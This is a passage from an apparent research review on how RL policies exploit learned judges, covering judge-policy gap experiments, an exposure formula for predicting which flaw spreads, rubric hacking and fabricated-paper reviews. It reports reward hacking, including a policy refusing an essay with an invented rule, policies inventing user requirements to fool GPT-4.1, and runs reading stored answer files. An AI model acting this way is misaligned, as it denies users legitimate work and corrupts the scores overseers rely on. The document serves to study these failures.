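Wang had also planned two comparisons for which the accounts predict different results. In each pair below, the first combination gives the judge the larger lead, so under the gap account, exploitation should start no sooner and go no deeper than with the second.

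| Policy and judge | Judge's lead (gap) | Judge's AUC | Onset (step) | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 2.40 | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B policy, 7B judge | 1.49 | 0.873 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B policy, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B policy, 3B judge | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37 | 0.65 |

Both comparisons are evidence against the gap account. In the first pair, the judge with the larger lead was exploited 3.5 times sooner and about twice as severely.

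The evidence on timing is less consistent than the table suggests. A simpler test is to hold the judge fixed and check whether the larger policy fools it sooner. Three of the four shared judges lasted slightly longer against the larger policy. But the 7-billion-parameter judge lasted 90 steps against the larger policy and an estimated 192 against the smaller one, as the gap account predicts. Under the rule Wang had fixed in advance, this counted as an effect of policy size. Wang set that verdict aside because the difference nearly disappears when onset is defined as h = 0.3 (45 steps against 49). This is reasonable because the curves for this judge flatten just below 0.5, so a small difference in height can greatly change when they cross it. The same sensitivity to the threshold inflates the first comparison in the table, where using the lower threshold reduces the factor from 3.5 to 2.6.

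Within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less deeply, but size was a poor guide to quality across families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, depth against the smaller policy was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

The experiment barely tests the most important case, a judge weaker than its policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it was hardly weaker, solving 58.5 per cent of the problems compared with the policy's 61. The policy fooled both this judge and one of the policy's own size almost completely, so the experiment could not show whether the smaller judge was easier to fool. Both policies are tiny by current standards. Wang also acknowledges that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two accounts statistically, especially as they share policies and judges.

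The runs also don't show whether a good judge prevents deep exploitation or only postpones it. Most ended after 150 to 200 steps, and the fooled fraction was still rising at that point with one of the Llama judges.

### Larger policies against the same judge

Other experiments have used larger policies. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against GPT-4o-mini. At all three sizes, the share of new credits that were wrong started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger policies wrote better answers but did not exploit the judge any faster. Gao and colleagues found much the same in 2022 with their two policy sizes. The larger policy gained less from training, and the difference between the judge's score and the gold score was almost the same for both.

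The best evidence for the gap account comes from creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of four sizes against a 4-billion-parameter judge and measured quality with a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. When the judge reasoned before answering, the quality of the largest policy's writing peaked at about step 130, and that of a policy half its size at about step 320. The two smallest policies were still near their peak when the measurements ended at about step 460. When the judge answered directly instead, the largest policy peaked at step 450, so policy size alone can't explain the early decline.

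Raychev and colleagues also found that using a judge larger than the policy helped. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that answered directly, increasing the judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the policy's peak rating by 231 points. On the chess rating scale they used, this means the better policy's stories would win about 79 per cent of comparisons with the other policy's. We would expect an improvement like this whether a better judge prevents exploitation or only delays it.

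Being much stronger than the policy doesn't make a judge safe, either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a policy with 8 billion parameters learned to write answers that fooled far stronger models, including GPT-4.1. This result counts against the gap account, but it also shows that judges that are good by ordinary standards can still be far from good enough to prevent exploitation.

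### Predicting which flaw a policy finds first

Both accounts reduce the judge to a single number, but a policy exploits particular flaws. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked which flaw a policy will exploit first. They studied 14 patterns of empty or formulaic answers that contain no solution but that some judges still accept. Their judges could see the correct answer and only had to compare it with the policy's.

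Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge then accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates to get a pattern's *exposure*:

exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of answers the policy writes per training step, p is the share of them that follow the pattern, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge accepts such an answer. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded answers per step that follow the pattern, and it can be measured before training starts.

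In one run, the policy wrote 256 answers per step. It produced one formulaic answer 2.13 per cent of the time, and the judge accepted that answer on 61 per cent of problems. It produced another only 0.59 per cent of the time, but the judge accepted that one on 90 per cent. The exposures are:

- 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3
- 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4

The policy exploited the first pattern, from step 60, although the judge was more easily fooled by the second.

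The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, and a pattern took over in 12 of them. In all 12, the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure. Ranking the patterns only by the judge's acceptance rate identified the right one in 6 of the 12 runs, and ranking them only by how often the policy used them did so in 2. Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions before ten further runs. The predictions were correct in all six runs with only two patterns, and in three of the four runs in which a rule blocked one of the patterns.

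A judge's overall accuracy did not indicate how safe it was, and a developer choosing between two judges on a standard test would have picked the worse one for training. One judge classified 97.9 per cent of ordinary answers correctly and the other 93.3 per cent, but on hard problems policies exploited the more accurate judge in three runs out of three and the other in one. The more accurate judge also accepted one particular empty answer on 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the other.

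### Hard problems and planted patterns

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The training method explains much of this. It compares each answer with seven others to the same problem, and the reward for an accepted answer is larger when the judge accepts few of the others. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, an accepted answer gets a weight of

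√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

On hard problems, the easily fooled judges accepted about 20 per cent of answers at first, which gave each accepted answer a weight of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 64 per cent, which gave a weight of about 0.7. An empty answer that the judge accepted therefore counted about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one.

Lyu and colleagues also had to plant the patterns. Before any intervention, only 19 of 174,760 answers followed any of the 14 patterns, and three runs without planting showed no exploitation in 300 steps. For the main runs, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 examples, after replacing the answers in about a quarter of them with empty or formulaic ones. In the runs with two patterns, they replaced only 3 to 3.8 per cent. The experiment therefore tests which of several available flaws a policy will exploit, but provides little evidence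 about how a policy comes to write such answers by itself.

The number of steps before a pattern spread was roughly 280 divided by its exposure, so a judge that accepts the pattern half as often takes about twice as long to fail. Without planting, no pattern's exposure could have been above 0.03, even if the judge had accepted it every time. If the rule held that far outside the tested range, exploitation would take around 10,000 steps. Seeing none in 300 steps is therefore weak evidence that a judge prevents exploitation rather than delaying it.

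A judge can do more than delay an exploitative pattern if it accepts the pattern less often than the policy's other answers to the same problem, because training then makes the pattern rarer. This standard is relative, so a judge can easily fail it on hard problems. If it rejects most of the policy's honest attempts, it might have to reject an empty answer more than 80 per cent of the time to meet the standard.

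Exposure predicts only which pattern spreads first. In three of the runs with two patterns, the second later replaced the first, and in each case the judge accepted the second more often. This may explain why judge quality was more closely related to depth than to onset in Wang's experiment. A policy starts with flaws it already produces, but it can later move to those the judge accepts most often.

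### What would separate the accounts

If a developer keeps the judge but replaces the policy with a much stronger one, the judge account predicts that exploitation will start at about the same point and go about as deep as before. The gap account predicts that it will start sooner and go deeper, perhaps suddenly once the policy overtakes the judge. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might break down for policies capable of deliberately manipulating a judge, and tests on two or three sizes of small policy can't rule out such a threshold.

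The exposure formula allows either outcome. A stronger policy writes fewer empty answers and solves more problems, which both make exploitation less likely. However, its remaining mistakes may be harder to see, in which case the judge would accept more of them. The false-positive rate on a fixed empty answer depends only on the judge, but on full arguments it also depends on how well the policy writes.

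A decisive experiment would train policies of at least four sizes from one model family against the same judge, with some policies clearly weaker than the judge and others clearly stronger. Repeating it with judges of several sizes from two families would show whether the result holds for other judges. Wang's proposed next steps include a smaller judge from the policy's own family, more judge sizes and a second task.

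The problems would need to be equally hard for each policy, for example ones that it solves in about one attempt out of five. Otherwise the stronger policies would face easier problems, and the results of Lyu and colleagues suggest that this alone could hide how much better those policies are at exploiting the judge. The researchers would also have to keep training well past the point where the fooled fraction seems to level off, and measure that fraction using known answers kept out of training.

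If the curves looked alike for policies weaker and stronger than the judge, that would be strong evidence against the gap account. If exploitation started sooner and became more severe once policies overtook the judge, a good judge would offer only temporary protection. If the curves differed but exposure, measured again for each policy, predicted all of them, developers could test a judge on the mistakes their own policy makes instead of measuring its general ability.

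## Do findings from mathematics hold for arguments with no answer key?

Policies also exploit judges on tasks with no answer key, where the exploitation can be harder to notice. Researchers can check a judge's verdicts against known answers in mathematics, but on open questions they usually have only a stronger judge to compare with. In one large experiment, a policy fooled the stronger judge too.

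The best measurements of how models exploit learned judges come from mathematics, because a program can check the final answer. For the same reason, developers need learned judges least in mathematics and most for arguments, which no program can check.

### Why open arguments might be easier or harder to exploit

Zhou's most effective defence, making the judge solve the problem first, doesn't carry over directly to essays, which have no final answer to match.

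A judge of mathematics can ignore how well a solution is written, because the writing doesn't affect whether the answer is correct. But clarity and order are part of what makes an argument good, so a judge of arguments would be less accurate if it ignored them. When the policy's prose becomes smoother, the developer may be seeing a real improvement, exploitation of the judge, or both.

On the other hand, an argument can get partial credit. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, where the judge rejected most honest attempts, so an empty answer that it accepted scored higher than most of them. A judge that marks arguments out of ten gives most honest attempts some credit, and gives slightly better arguments slightly more, so a trick has to score well to stand out. But partial credit also lets a policy collect many small gains from small tricks.

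Many arguments also rely on sources, and a judge can check whether a source contains a quoted passage. Judges in Khan and colleagues' debates depended heavily on verified quotations, but checking a quotation can't reveal a flaw in the reasoning.

### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested judges on a broad mix of everyday requests. Like Gao and colleagues, the team used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict its scores from about 164,000 examples. Some of these smaller judges gave a score directly, while others learned to reason first by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and then training with a reward for matching its scores.

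Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters were trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, the gold judge scored their answers to 1,000 new requests. The gold score eventually fell for policies trained against judges that scored directly, as described earlier, but kept rising for those trained against reasoning judges. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem.

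When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the trained Llama policy refused, cited an invented rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. It used this strategy consistently in the 100 answers the researchers inspected. The gold judge's instructions already prohibited such tricks, and adding rules aimed at this one did not stop it.

The strategy also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed rival. The table gives scores for two Llama policies with 8 billion parameters, and for two much stronger models:

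| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, trained on a reasoning judge's scores | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Llama, trained on a reasoning judge's comparisons | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

The policy trained on comparisons had learned to add invented requirements to the user's request. GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as real and mark down the competing response for not meeting them.

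The gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped, probably when the policies learned what worked. Most of Haosen Wang's runs on school mathematics ended after 150 to 200 steps, which could have been too early to show a late change like this.

Measuring how well each judge agreed with the gold judge would not have predicted these results. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored directly, using criteria written by the gold judge, agreed with the gold judge slightly better than an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.897 versus 0.893, where 1 is perfect). Yet the gold judge's scores fell for policies trained against the first judge and rose for those trained against the second.

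Imitation may explain some of this. Judges that learned to reason without copying the gold judge's reasoning led to the usual rise and fall. A judge that does copy it may pick up the same weaknesses, so a policy trained against the copy also learns to exploit the original. Imitation can't explain all of it, because no judge in the experiment had imitated GPT-4.1.

### What a gold judge can prove

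Suppose an answer has quality q. The training judge scores it q + e and the gold judge scores it q + g, where e and g are their errors. The gap between the scores is e − g. Quality cancels out, so the gap measures only how much more the training judge overrates the answer than the gold judge does.

If training lowers quality by 2 points and raises both errors by 5, both scores rise by 3 and the gap stays the same, so the scores don't show that the policy has become worse.

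*Rubric Dropout* (2026) defends using gold judges by arguing that a fixed bias in either judge can't widen the gap between their scores. That is correct, but a judge's bias can change when the answers do. In the reasoning experiment, the gold judge could not overrate invented refusals until a policy began to write them. A gold judge could also underrate a new style that is good, and the gap would then grow without any exploitation.

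A falling gold score is therefore better evidence than a rising one. If it falls while the training judge's score climbs, at least one judge is mis-scoring the change, more likely the training judge, because the policy was trained to raise its score. If both scores rise, the answers may be better, or the policy may have found an error that the judges share. People could tell which had happened in this experiment because a refusal is clearly not an essay. A hidden flaw in a well-written argument would have been much harder to spot.

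### Scoring against a list of criteria

When a rubric supplies the reward, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, such as naming a drug's main side effects. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This should make an open question more like mathematics, because each criterion has something close to a right answer.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, whose stronger judge made fewer mistakes throughout training, the remaining mistakes were of a kind that hardly arises when a judge compares two numbers. The team used GPT-5.4 to help sort 53,447 cases in which a judge gave credit that three stronger models all refused:

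- In 36 per cent, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
- In 35 per cent, the judge gave credit for something that the answer had left unstated.
- In 29 per cent, the judge accepted a related point in place of the one required.

The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, in almost the same proportions.

The rubrics also caused a problem. The three stronger models compared a policy's answers to medical questions before and after it was trained against the stronger judge. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4 per cent when they were not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

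The likely reason is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while less than 9 per cent rewarded avoiding faults or getting facts right. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The policy's answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. A rubric for the speed-camera argument could similarly reward crash figures, costs and a reply to critics, and a policy could add all of these without fixing the flaw.

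These verdicts also come from models, which might be biased against long answers. The policy trained against the stronger judge kept improving on *HealthBench*, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. But about three quarters of the weight in those criteria also rewards answers for including things, so a policy could improve on the benchmark and still have the same faults.

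The team did find a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. As the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria, the two probabilities move closer together. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped narrowing or began to widen partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the three stronger models' rubric score peaked. The training judge's score, meanwhile, kept rising. Because the measure tracks progress on the rubric, it can't reveal faults that the rubric doesn't cover. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair a rubric's defects before training begins.

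### Unsound papers

Scientific papers are long arguments with evidence, and some developers want models to review them. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (*BadScientist*, 2025) had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers about experiments nobody had run, and had three OpenAI models review them. The team used real submissions to the conference ICLR to set a pass mark that matched the conference's acceptance rate of about 32 per cent.

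At that mark, the reviewers accepted 32 to 67 per cent of the fabricated papers, depending on how GPT-5 presented them, so they accepted fabricated papers at least as readily as real ones. At a slightly lower mark, where a real paper has an even chance of acceptance, they accepted up to 82 per cent of the fabricated papers.

The reviewers sometimes flagged a problem and passed the paper anyway. o3, which raised concerns most often, questioned the integrity of 26 to 51 per cent of the papers but still gave a passing score to between a quarter and half of those. The team then asked the reviewers to check explicitly for fabrication, using 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers with a warning rose from 57 to 86 per cent, but the share accepted also rose, from 28 to 44 per cent. Real papers may account for part of the rise in acceptances. The models correctly identified papers as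 real or fabricated between 45 and 67 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

GPT-5 received no feedback from the reviewers and was not trained against them, so these figures measure the reviewers before any optimisation pressure. The figures may also be a little unfair to the reviewers, because an invented result can look exactly like a real one on the page, the reviewers could not run code, and the study did not test whether humans would have done better.

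*SoundnessBench* (2026) avoids that objection by asking models to judge research proposals, which have no results to fake. On 327 proposals that experts had also assessed, models approved about 65 per cent of those the experts considered weak. A stricter prompt cut this to about 15 per cent, but the models' overall score (macro-F1) rose only from 48.7 to 56.6 per cent, which implies that they also rejected many good proposals. The stricter prompt seems to have made the models harsher more than it improved their ability to tell good proposals from bad ones.

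### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, another researcher agreed with a given preference 53 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 per cent, counting only cases where the rater felt strongly confident. For the final test, the team kept 92 pairs in which a confident rater had scored one proposal at least 2 points above the other. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77 per cent of the time.

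On the same pairs, models scored between about 41 and 60 per cent. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, and most of the others' scores were indistinguishable from guessing. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The comparison also favours people somewhat, because they could talk to a colleague and change their minds.

Baig and colleagues traced some of the errors to the question that had prompted each proposal. Raters were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but models did so anyway when both proposals answered the same one. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score, this implies that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Removing the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

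A policy trained on verdicts like these would probably improve its presentation first, because a judge that can't predict which proposal will succeed can still reward the one that reads better. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written proposals with papers that people went on to publish, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

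The low agreement between researchers is a problem for every method that relies on human labels. A judge trained on the unfiltered preferences would have learned mostly noise, and spot checks by a single researcher would have been little better. Findings from mathematics don't reveal this problem, because two competent people who check the same sum almost always agree.

### A judge in commercial use

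*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of work with systems that review contracts, legal compliance and code. One model repeatedly rewrote the reviewing system's instructions, and a program kept the versions that scored better. This optimises for the judge's scores without changing any model's weights.

In one case, the judge compared the system's explanations with those of human reviewers. The share it accepted rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent after the system's instructions were changed to require every explanation to open with terms the judge favoured, but the system became no more precise at finding defects. In another case, a correct warning about missing tax clauses was wrongly labelled a mistake, and the optimising model deleted the rules that had produced it.

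Wahi also tried to improve a judge of code quality by rewriting its rubric. The judge's scores matched the reference scores exactly in 46.3 per cent of cases at the start and 42.6 per cent after four rewrites. Making it give its reasons before its score raised exact matches to 51.9 per cent, although Hwang and colleagues had found that reasoning first tended to make judges easier to persuade. These figures are better treated as examples than as measurements, because they come from single runs on small test sets and a model supplied 39 of the 54 sets of reference scores.

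One test case had, by accident, an expected answer that no honest analysis could produce. Some runs passed it because they had found stored copies of the answers, and they scored 100 per cent on the whole set. Once Wahi sealed off those files, the same system scored 68.1 per cent. Wahi now includes impossible cases on purpose, so that a perfect score signals a problem.

### Planting flaws in the evidence

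To settle the question, experimenters would need to know which arguments are unsound without relying on another judge. They could plant flaws in finished arguments, but the model being trained keeps writing new arguments, and someone would have to label each one.

It would be easier to plant the flaws in the evidence. Each question could come with a file of facts about an invented city, like the fixed list of evidence the Old Bailey prosecutors had. Some of the facts would be traps. For example, the file might show on one page that crashes fell by a third at junctions with new cameras, and on another that the city had picked those junctions after an unusually bad year. An argument that credits the cameras with the whole fall, without allowing for how the junctions were chosen, is unsound whatever its style. Only the experimenters would know where the traps were, and they could check whether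 each argument fell into one.

The judge would see the file but not the list of traps, and a policy would train on the judge's score. The main measurements over the course of training would be the share of arguments that fall into a trap and the scores the judge gives them. Some files should support neither side, like Wahi's impossible cases, to test whether the judge gives high scores to confident arguments based on them.

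Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built something close to this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They plant known biases in a rubric judge so they can see when a policy starts to exploit those biases. Planting traps in the evidence instead would leave the judge unchanged, so the experiment would measure weaknesses the judge already has.

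The same policy and judge should also train on mathematics. The problems and files should be matched so that the policy starts with the same share of sound answers on both, and the judge with the same false-positive rate. Otherwise a difference in difficulty could look like a difference between mathematics and argument. Reviewers with plenty of time should read some arguments that avoid every trap, in case the policy has learned errors that nobody planted.

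If the judge's false-positive rate rose at about the same speed for arguments and mathematics, developers could use results from mathematics as a guide to how long a judge will stay reliable. If it rose faster for arguments, those results would be too optimistic. If it rose more slowly, the next step would be to remove partial credit, and then the quotable sources, to find out which had slowed the rise.
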